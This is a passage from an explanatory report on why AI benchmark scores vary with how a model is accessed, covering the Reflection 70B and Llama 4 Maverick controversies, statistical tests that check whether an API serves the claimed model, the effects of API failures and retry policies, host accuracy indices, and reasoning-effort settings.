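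The private API also created a new problem because outsiders couldn't see what was running behind it. In gileneo's *Reflection 70b benchmarks are not real*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users claimed that the API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They pointed to answers in which the model seemed to identify itself as Claude, and to how it divided text into tokens, which differs between model families. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied training data and ran the API, later published a review of the incident. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*, he confirmed that some of the strange behaviour could be reproduced but denied that anyone had used Claude.

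In October, Shumer conceded that the model hadn't achieved the benchmark results he had reported, and apologised, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). It was harder to establish which model the private API had been running. Everyone could test the same downloadable weights, but for the API, users had only its outputs and Chaudhary's account to go on.

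### The Llama 4 Maverick build on Arena

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, another open-weight model, and advertised a rating of 1417 on Arena. In the launch text, which Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

The discovery came from Meta's fine print rather than from statistics. The fine print described the Arena entry as "optimized for conversationality", as TechCrunch first reported, according to an article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database. Meta had submitted the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid custom versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Arena had therefore correctly rated the model that Meta sent, but it was a mistake to treat that rating as a rating of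 the public model.

Arena responded within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, responses and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons in these battles. Arena then changed its rules and added the downloadable version. By 11 April, that version ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AIChief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark* (2025).

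### Checking identity by comparing answers

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a hidden instruction to tell three open models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models became much less likely to identify themselves correctly. Even without the instruction, they could generally report only their family name and developer, not their size or whether they were quantized.

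Checking for identical answers doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues turned randomness off and sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software can change a word, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare many answers from the suspect endpoint with many from a reference copy, a version of the model that the auditor trusts. The test works as follows:

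1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments there were 25, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens.
2. Send each prompt to both copies about ten times, with the same settings and enough randomness for the answers to vary.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Average these counts for pairs within the reference sample (A), pairs within the endpoint's sample (B), and pairs with one answer from each (C).
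4. Calculate the distance between the samples, A + B − 2C.
5. Mix all the answers together, deal them into two random groups and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

If both samples come from the same model, answers should match at about as many positions within each sample as between the two, so the distance should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the reference match at 10 positions on average, two from the endpoint match at 14, and an answer from each match at only 9. The distance is then 10 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 6. If fewer than 5% of the random groupings give a distance that large, the test flags the endpoint.

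With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Watermarking slightly changes a model's word choice so that a company can recognise its text later. The test was much weaker at detecting fp16, a mild reduction in precision. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. The test caught every such swap among 13 models except those between Llama models, where its power was as low as 75%.

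Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

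The test becomes much weaker if the endpoint uses the wrong model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantized copy of a Llama model and the rest from the full-precision original, the test flagged the endpoint about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag one that used only the original. For an index, missing this substitution may not matter much, because quantizing Llama 3 70B lowered its MMLU score only from 78.2% to 77.8%. Mixing in a much weaker model would lower the score more, but it would also be easier to detect.

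### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Tests from 2026 need fewer tokens or can detect smaller shares of substituted answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works because language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, a letter or a colour, each model gives some answers more often than others, in a pattern that differs between models. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares how often each answer appears with how often it appears in a stored record of 5,000 answers from the trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test, a standard way of comparing counts, gives a result for each question. A formula then combines the five results so that a strong result on one question still counts when the others are weak.

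The researchers tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, substituting each model for each of the others. The answers clearly distinguished honest endpoints from substitutes in all 240 combinations, even within one model family. For the four models studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Auditing one of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

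An auditor can also use the same answers to estimate how often an endpoint uses a fallback. If the auditor has records for both models, the method finds the mixture that best explains the observed answers. In simulations with an even mix of two models, its typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. An evaluator could use this to check a host's statement about its fallback rate, if the host treats these simple questions like any others. The method wouldn't detect Anthropic's fallback, because that depends on the content of the request and a question about colours wouldn't trigger it.

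The main weakness is that a change of settings can look like a change of model. When Miao and colleagues added a short neutral instruction or shortened the output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the audits, but some other models often failed. Larger changes, such as adding a persona, made GPT-6 Sol fail every time, even though the model had not changed. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the settings first. The researchers also ran the models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so their detection rates may not apply to a model at max effort.

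*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to tolerate these differences. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the claimed model and uses it to calculate how improbable each of the endpoint's answers is. A host's choice of temperature or repetition penalties tends to shift the improbability of all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain very improbable after adjusting for that shift. The test makes this adjustment, counts the outliers, and flags the endpoint if there are more than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

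API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open models. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, API-TAIL detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, given the same tolerance for different settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, API-TAIL's detection rate fell to 33% in one experiment with short answers, and detection failed almost completely in another with long answers.

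### No reference copy for closed models

All these tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. An auditor can download the weights of an open model, but the developers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra keep the weights private. API-TAIL can't work on a closed model at all, because the auditor has to run the model to calculate the probabilities.

Miao and colleagues used the developers' official APIs as references for closed models, an approach that can also be used to check a reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* with Gao and colleagues' test, and found that one unofficial reseller's GPT-5 gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's. But if the evaluator already uses OpenAI's official API, there is no separate reference to compare it with, so this method can't show whether the API runs the model that OpenAI announced.

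The evaluator can still compare today's answers with answers saved on launch day, which would reveal an unannounced update or an alias that now points to a different model. It can also compare two of a developer's endpoints, such as Astra and Sol, to check that they behave differently. Neither comparison proves which model is behind a name. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

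Stronger proof would require the provider's cooperation. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which software and weights are running inside it. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way on an Nvidia chip, and it produced text only about 3% more slowly when handling 64 simultaneous requests. The provider would have to offer these certificates and publish a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which it could do without releasing the weights. The evaluator would then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider.

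## How do API failures change a score?

Even when a request reaches the right model, the answer may arrive incomplete or not at all. If the evaluator marks the question wrong, the model loses points for a fault in the connection. A model that would otherwise score 65 but loses 6% of its answers this way scores about 61. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 at launch, so failures on that scale could have hidden an improvement of almost four points. There is no public evidence that they did.

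### Errors and ordinary-looking answers

Some failures produce an error that the evaluator's software can act on. For example, hosts limit how many requests a customer may send in a given time, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can easily exceed the limit. The API then rejects the request with an error code, and the software can wait and resend it.

The software also detects timeouts, because it sets the time limit. In Epoch AI's tests of different hosts, the default limit was ten minutes per response. Models tend to reason longest on the hardest questions, so timeouts mostly affect those, and a retry may time out too.

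An empty reply is easy to miss because the API can report that the request succeeded even when the text is blank or cut off. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the HLE-Diamond grader records the final answer as "None" if it can't find one, which doesn't match the reference answer. An evaluator who looks only at the verdicts can't tell a blank reply from a wrong answer.

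An answer that the host cuts off too early can look normal. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, so the evaluator requests a high output limit. Some hosts in Epoch AI's tests, including SiliconFlow and Cerebras, stopped the model before it reached the limit they advertised. The evaluator gets pages of sensible reasoning but no final answer. Many APIs report why the model stopped in a separate field, so the evaluator's software can detect the problem by checking that field.

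A model can also get stuck repeating part of its response until it reaches the output limit. Epoch AI calls this a "doom loop" and saw it rarely. The stop reason is the same as for a long answer that ran out of space, so someone has to read the text to tell the two apart. If the model loops on every host, it is fair to count the answer as wrong, because customers would have the same problem. If it loops on only one host, the host is probably at fault.

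Depending on the API, a blocked question may return an error or a polite refusal. Sending the same question again usually doesn't help, because its content triggered the block. The evaluator learns that a customer wouldn't get an answer, but not whether the model could have given the right one.

Finally, the way an evaluator sends a request can make a complete answer worse than it should be. Most hosts accept OpenAI's Chat Completions request format, which lets evaluators use the same software for many models. But some companies support only part of their own API's features in this format. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on the benchmark tau-bench between its own API format and Chat Completions. A host that ignores the reasoning-effort setting also returns complete answers without reporting an error.

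### Wrong, dropped or repeated

If an evaluator counts failed requests as wrong answers, and the failures affect easy and hard questions equally, the score is

measured score = S(1 − e)

Here S is the score without failures and e is the share of requests that fail. With S = 65 and e = 0.06, the result is 61.1.

If failures are more common on some questions than on others, the formula needs one more number, h, which is the score the model would have got on the failed questions:

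counted as wrong: S − e × h

dropped: (S − e × h) / (1 − e)

Dropping failed questions can raise a model's score if hard questions fail more often, even though it seems fairer than marking them wrong. Suppose a test has 600 easy questions, of which the model gets 85% right, and 400 hard ones, of which it gets 35% right. Its true score is 65%. If 60 of the hard questions time out, the model loses 21 correct answers, but dropping all 60 questions leaves it with 629 correct out of 940, or 66.9%.

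| What the evaluator does with the 60 failures | Correct answers / questions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats them until they work | 650 / 1,000 | 65.0% |
| Counts them as wrong | 629 / 1,000 | 62.9% |
| Drops them | 629 / 940 | 66.9% |

The same 6% failure rate can therefore lower the score by two points or raise it by two. The loss is smaller than in the first example because the model would have got most of these questions wrong anyway.

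Developers sometimes leave questions out too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI attributes this to problems with the test infrastructure. If a model solved 70% of the 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved. That range is wide enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

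On long tasks, rare failures add up. If a terminal task takes 200 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of failing, about 18% of tasks will have at least one failure. A harness that retries the failed request can continue the task, but one that doesn't retry loses all the work done so far.

A failure can even raise an index score. AA-Omniscience rewards models for declining to answer rather than answering wrongly, and its grader has a category for questions the model didn't attempt. Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right, gets 40% wrong and declines 10%. A fault then makes a tenth of all its replies blank. If the grader treats the blanks as declined questions, the model's accuracy falls from 50% to 45%, but its non-hallucination score rises from 20% to about 35%. With the current weights, the model loses 0.5 index points for accuracy and gains about 0.7 for non-hallucination, so the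 fault raises its index score by about 0.2 points.

### Epoch AI's test of hosts

To measure how much these problems matter, Epoch AI ran the same open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the host. It tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at three effort levels and four Chinese models: GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905 Instruct. OpenRouter, the routing service, paid for the experiments on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

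GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so evaluators usually run it 8 to 32 times and average the results. To save money, Epoch AI ran it four times for each host. Its software retried a failed request up to three times and counted the answer as wrong if the retries also failed. Epoch AI left out hosts whose output limits were too low for a model. For example, GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, and Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras allowed fewer.

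Counting API failures as wrong answers made sense for comparing hosts, because a customer also suffers when a host keeps rejecting requests. It would be a poor way to compare models. Epoch AI doesn't do this on its benchmarking hub, where, except in extreme cases, it makes sure no errors remain before it reports a score.

The choice of host affected every model's score, though by different amounts. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 on 15 hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart of the results, in which Together AI and Fireworks scored around 80% while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%. Random guessing would get 25%. The gap between hosts is too large to be explained by chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for GPT-OSS on the same test, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and those differences weren't statistically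 significant.

If lost answers caused the whole gap, the formula S(1 − e) implies that Mancer and AtlasCloud each lost more than half of their answers. This is plausible for Mancer, which returned rate-limit errors and empty or incomplete replies. AtlasCloud also returned empty or incomplete replies. Epoch AI didn't calculate how much each fault contributed, so some of the gap may have come from how these hosts ran the model.

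The route to a host also affected the score. GLM-4.6 on Fireworks scored around 80% when Epoch AI used Fireworks' own API, but through OpenRouter, Fireworks returned rate-limit errors and incomplete replies. An evaluator who recorded only "GLM-4.6 on Fireworks" would leave out the route, which explains the difference.

Hosts were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6 than the older Qwen3. Epoch AI explains that new models often come with bugs that hosts fix over time. Each host has to set up its serving software for each new model, including the template that puts a conversation into the format the model learned in training. An outdated template or a bug in the software can make answers worse without causing an error.

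Hosts fixed several such problems quickly after OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025. Artificial Analysis had run the mathematics exam AIME 2025 on the model 32 times per host. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* on 15 August that the median score was 93.3% on six hosts, 86.7% on Groq and 80% on Microsoft Azure. A Microsoft employee traced Azure's result to outdated serving software that ignored the effort setting. By 20 August, Groq and Azure had both reached 93.3%, but Amazon's score had fallen from 83.3% to 80%.

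This is awkward for index providers, because people most want a score when a model is new. The problem mainly affects open-weight models. The developer's own API can serve as a reference, but Epoch AI notes that it often has weaker data protection than other hosts, so an evaluator with a private test set might prefer not to send questions there.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

On 4 August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which measures how much of an open-weight model's accuracy a host preserves. Artificial Analysis runs the official weights on its own machines, at the precision the developer recommends, to get a reference result. It then reports each host's result as a percentage of that reference. The first models covered were GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

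The index has three equally weighted tests. The first has 500 tasks in which the model must call tools, which means writing a correctly formatted instruction for another program. The second has 250 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The third has 25 questions about sets of long documents, with around 100,000 tokens of input each.

These tests are sensitive to different faults. Tool calls fail if the host's software parses the model's instructions incorrectly. The exam questions are hard to answer if the host cuts the model's reasoning short. A host that can't handle the full set of documents may remove text the model needs.

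Artificial Analysis found that two of these faults caused large drops in score. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the lowest output limits scored half the reference or less on the exam questions. Some gpt-oss-120b hosts scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference. The lowest-scoring hosts of both models produced about half as many output tokens as the reference. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro hosts matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

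Averaging the three tests can make a severe fault look moderate. A host that gets half the reference score on the exam questions and matches the reference on the other two tests still averages 83%. For GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* lists DeepInfra at 73%, Scaleway at 75%, and FriendliAI, Nebius and Fireworks at 100%. DeepInfra and Scaleway must therefore have lost more than half the reference score on one test or scored below the reference on several.

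Quantization alone doesn't determine accuracy. The same page labels both DeepInfra's and Nebius's copies of GLM-5.2 as FP4, a format that stores numbers in four bits, yet Nebius matched the reference and DeepInfra was far below it. A host that does badly with one model may also do well with another. In Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, DeepInfra's standard endpoint got 97%, while its "Turbo" endpoint for the same model was four times as fast but got 84%. Across all hosts measured there, scores ranged from 70% for Cloudflare to 101% for Amazon Bedrock.

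A score of 101% doesn't mean that Amazon improved the model. Both the host's score and the reference score vary by chance, so Artificial Analysis gives each result a 95% confidence interval that accounts for both. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* explains that it estimates the uncertainty from the differences between repeated runs and combines the three tests "in quadrature", which means adding the squares of their margins and taking the square root. If the margins were 3, 4 and 12 points, the margin of the equally weighted average would be

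√(3² + 4² + 12²) / 3 = 13 / 3 ≈ 4.3 points

If the interval includes 100%, Artificial Analysis treats the host as matching the reference. The total would be much smaller without the third test's large margin, so it makes sense to repeat the noisiest test most often. In version 1.1, released in November, Artificial Analysis increased the long-document test from 10 runs to 25, but it still runs the tool-calling test 3 times and the exam questions 10 times.

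The reference copy can have faults too. For Meta's Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to add a fix to the software that reads the model's tool calls. It publishes the software versions and settings of each reference copy so others can check or repeat its work. Each result describes a host on a given date, and the host may change its software the next day. Like other tests that need the model's weights, this one can't check closed models.

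Low accuracy and failed requests are separate problems. Since 3 November, Artificial Analysis has also published the share of requests that fail on the host's side. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* counts rate limits and timeouts as failures, but not safety blocks or answers cut off by the evaluator's own token limit. The table shows five of the 15 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from November 2026.

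| Host of gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy compared with the reference | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | 100% | 0.0% |
| CoreWeave | 100% | 11.9% |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 31.6% |
| Together AI | 81% | 7.3% |
| Google Vertex | 78% | 0.0% |

DeepInfra failed almost a third of the requests, but its answers were nearly as accurate as the reference's. Google Vertex had an error rate of 0.0% but much lower accuracy. An evaluator could get a good score from DeepInfra by retrying failed requests, but retrying wouldn't help with Google Vertex because its requests hadn't failed.

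### What thirty attempts can fix

For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis makes up to 30 attempts when an API request fails. If all 30 fail, someone reviews the question by hand. The company doesn't publish results if persistent failures have affected them.

This is enough to handle most temporary errors. If each attempt fails independently with probability q, all n attempts fail with probability qⁿ. At DeepInfra's failure rate of 31.6%, four attempts would leave about 1% of requests unanswered, and 30 would leave practically none. Real failures aren't independent, though. A host that is overloaded now may still be overloaded a second later, so the software also has to wait between attempts.

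Even failure rates that seem modest could affect a ranking if the evaluator doesn't retry failed requests. In November, the eight hosts of a newer DeepSeek V4 Pro had failure rates between 0.0% and 5.6%, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*. At 5.6%, a true score of 65 would fall to 61.4 if the evaluator counted every failure as a wrong answer.

Retries aren't completely neutral. If a model gets stuck in a loop and the request times out, a retry gives it a second chance that it wouldn't get after an ordinary wrong answer. But this bias is probably much smaller than the one from counting every connection failure against the model.

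Some questions stay blocked even after 30 attempts. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that these may lower a closed model's score if every available API blocks them, but says the effect isn't material. That is plausible for most models, because 20 blocked questions on HLE-Diamond would lower the index by at most 0.2 points. But Claude Fable 5.1 would have lost about 2.5 points to declined requests without its fallback models.

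Some benchmarks in the index also have their own rules for errors. An AutomationBench-AA task that ends in an error scores zero, as does a GDP.pdf attempt that is missing or that the endpoint can't process. If the best model at the launch of version 5, which scored 33% on GDP.pdf, had lost 6% of its attempts there, its index score would have fallen by only 0.1 points. A fault that affected only Terminal-Bench-Science would have to lower a model's score on that benchmark by about 27 percentage points to lower its index score by four points.

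The retry policy's main weakness is that only an error triggers an automatic retry. A complete-looking answer from a badly configured host goes straight to the grader, and so does a blank or truncated reply unless the software checks for it. The published policy has no rule for these cases. Evaluators can find many of these cases by counting replies that have no final answer or that ended at the output limit. Another simple check is to compare the host's average number of output tokens with a trusted endpoint's, since the worst hosts in the Endpoint Accuracy Index produced so few.

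When Artificial Analysis measures hosts, it sends identical requests from its main account and from independent test accounts, because a host might give a known evaluator better service than ordinary customers. If the results differ materially, it investigates. This check wouldn't reveal a fault that affects all customers equally.

### When the developer's own endpoint is at fault

Using the developer's own API avoids many of the problems with outside hosts, but the developer can make mistakes too. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three bugs that reduced the quality of Claude's answers on Anthropic's service between August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality output more often than it should have.

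The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic hasn't said how much this would have changed a benchmark score, but if the affected answers were 10 percentage points less accurate, a score would have fallen by 0.08 points at first and by 1.6 points in the worst hour.

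The loss could have been larger on long tasks because the routing was "sticky". After one request went to the wrong server, later requests from the same user were likely to go there too, so a single task could have used the wrong server for most of its steps. An evaluator who repeated the task soon afterwards might have got the same poor result and concluded that the result was reliable.

Many users noticed that something was wrong before Anthropic explained it. The Decoder reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. On 12 September, it found that one of the bugs had also affected Claude Opus 3, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). It closed the incident on 17 September. In a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

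An evaluator could have checked the score by comparing answers from Anthropic's API with those from a second host. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI also offered Claude, and far fewer requests went to the wrong servers there. A better result on either one wouldn't have identified the bug, but it would have been a reason to rerun the test before publishing the score.

Sometimes the fault is in a developer's product while its API works normally. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and stated that the API was unaffected. An evaluator who used Claude Code as a harness could have recorded a lower score that month, while one who sent requests directly to the API would have seen no change.

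## How much does the reasoning-effort setting change a score?

On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 29 points higher at max effort than at low. That is more than the 26 points that separated the leading model from the best model with downloadable weights when version 5 came out. An evaluator who tests the right model and receives every answer can therefore still publish a misleading score because of the effort setting in the request.

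### What the setting does to a request

Before it answers, a reasoning model generates reasoning tokens, in which it plans, tries approaches and checks them. OpenAI hides these tokens from API customers but charges for them as output. The effort setting guides how much the model reasons, but the amount also depends on the task. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones at every effort level. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a guide to its Inspect testing software, notes that GPT-5.6 models may do no reasoning on an easy prompt, even at a high setting.

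Effort also affects how a model uses tools. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* explains that at higher effort Claude reasons for longer, makes more tool calls and checks more of its work. A terminal task at high effort can therefore take more steps, with more reasoning before each one.

Older models such as Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 instead have a token budget, a stated number of tokens for reasoning. Anthropic and Google have since deprecated budgets in favour of levels. A level doesn't specify a number of tokens, and a low level doesn't guarantee that the model will use few. In *thinkingLevel*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user listed nine similarly difficult requests sent to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at low effort. Seven used between 100 and about 3,200 reasoning tokens, and the other two used almost 63,000 each.

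A cap on output covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns a blank reply. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for both at first. Raising the effort without raising the cap can lower a score, because longer reasoning reaches the cap more often.

### Why "high" at one company isn't "high" at another

AI companies use different scales for reasoning effort. Mistral's reasoning models have only two settings, none and high. The top level on Google's recent Gemini models is high. DeepSeek offers low, high and max, and GPT-6 Astra has five levels from low to max. When Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Argon (high) below Claude Opus 5.5 (max), both models were at their highest setting.

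Even for a single model, the meaning of "high" can depend on the software that sends the request. Older Claude models accept only a budget of reasoning tokens, so the software has to convert the word into a number. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used LiteLLM, which converted "high" to 4,096 tokens by default. For the same generation of Claude, Inspect converts "high" to 16,000 tokens and "low" to 4,096. OpenRouter sets the budget for "high" to 80% of the output limit, or 51,200 tokens if the limit is 64,000. Three evaluators could therefore report results for the same Claude model at "high" after giving it very different reasoning budgets.

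OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models also have a higher effort level, max, while earlier ones stop at xhigh. If an evaluator always uses the highest level, part of the improvement from one generation to the next may come from the extra level. This can't explain the tie between Astra and Sol, since both have max.

### How far scores move on the index

The table combines results that Artificial Analysis published for Astra on version 5 and the earlier version 4.3.2. The tokens and times are for version 5.

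| Effort | Score on v4.3.2 | Score on v5 | Output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46 | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 50 | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 51 | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 52 | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 53 | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium effort gains the most points for the extra tokens, adding 9 points on version 5 for 77% more tokens. Going from high to max adds only 2 points, although it more than doubles both the tokens and the time.

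Astra's spread doubled between the two versions, from 7 points to 14. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.1 Sol's also doubled, from 10 points on version 4.3 to 20 on version 5, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max, while the cost per task rises about tenfold, from $0.98 to $10.04. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why effort matters more now. A plausible reason is that version 5 gives more weight to long, multi-step tasks, where a model has more opportunities to use the extra effort.

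A spread of 23 points is large enough to change the ranking. Opus 5.5 was the overall leader when version 5 launched, but at low effort it scores one point less than Claude Haiku 5.5, a much lower-ranked model, does at max effort. If someone published those two scores without the effort levels, readers would think the models were about equally capable.

### Three levels with the same result

The clearest known false tie of this kind involves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock. When Epoch AI compared hosts on GPQA Diamond, the model did equally well at low, medium and high effort because Bedrock didn't receive the correct effort setting from OpenRouter.

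Such a run can look normal. An evaluator might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help gpt-oss-120b with science, when they had actually tested the same configuration three times. The scores might not match exactly, because with four runs of 198 questions, chance alone would typically separate two identical configurations by up to about two points.

The fault was probably in the handover between the two companies. According to UK AISI's guide, Inspect can pass an effort setting for this model directly to Bedrock, so Bedrock can evidently accept one. Epoch AI doesn't say what effort level the model ran at. It says that one bug at an intermediary has since been mostly fixed, but not whether it was this one.

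Epoch AI could see the problem because it had tested all three effort levels. An evaluator who tested only "high" would have had a single believable score. Microsoft Azure's software initially ignored the effort setting for the same model, but that error was easier to notice because the model scored much higher on other hosts.

### How a default hides the fault

If a request arrives without an effort level, the host uses a default. If an intermediary dropped the setting from every request to GPT-6 Astra, whose default is medium, all five levels would score about 52 on version 5. The low result would be 9 points too high and the max result 5 points too low, but the medium result would be correct. An evaluator who checked the connection by repeating a known medium result would therefore miss the error.

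The same thing happens if the evaluator forgets to choose a level. According to UK AISI, the default is medium for Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, high for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and max for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A test that left the setting blank for every model would run Kimi at max and Astra at medium, even though both got the same instructions. That would cut Astra's lead over Kimi on version 5 from 11 points to 6.

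Defaults can also change between versions of a model. Microsoft's programming reference page *ReasoningEffort type* gives the default as none for GPT-5.1 and medium for earlier models. An evaluator who left the setting blank when switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have turned reasoning off. UK AISI's table lists the default for GPT-5.1 as medium, so even careful documentation can be inconsistent about what a blank setting means.

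It helps when a host rejects a setting it can't apply. OpenAI's API returns an error for requests that set Astra's effort to "none", and Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* promises to reject an unsupported level instead of silently changing it. Vercel's gateway instead converts some effort levels into token budgets or a smaller set of levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro runs low-effort requests at high effort, according to UK AISI, so its low and high scores should match even when everything works as documented.

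The simplest way to check that the setting reached the model is to count tokens. Astra used more than five times as many tokens at max as at low, so if two levels that are far apart use about the same number on the same tasks, the setting probably didn't reach the model. The count has to come from the API's usage record because OpenAI's reasoning tokens don't appear in the answer.

### More effort isn't always better

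Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher effort setting brought equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. They compared two settings for each of four models. Three Claude models were tested with no reasoning and at high effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini was tested at low and high. The comparison was part of their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models as agents that use tools over many steps. The whole project covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, each one attempt at a task, and cost about $40,000.

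The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most cases, which ignores the ties. If effort made no difference and each combination were a coin toss, 21 or more out of 36 would come up about one time in five. The result is good evidence that higher effort doesn't always help, but weak evidence that it lowers accuracy. The models tested also date from 2025, and the "high" setting for the Claude models was only 4,096 tokens.

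*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models and examined the results task by task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. Terminal-Bench 2.1 made up 16% of the index when Astra came out, so a change of three tasks would have moved the total by about 0.5 points, more than the 0.3-point gap between Astra and Sol.

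But Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per effort level, and a model can fail a task that it usually solves. When they made four runs on another coding benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as would be expected by chance. They therefore don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder for the model.

The cost increase is much clearer. On tasks a model solved at every level, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are changes to real software, the average cost of such a task for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the average number of requests rose from 15 to 28. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery (2026)* likewise found, across 140 runs, that effort most clearly affected the resources agents used.

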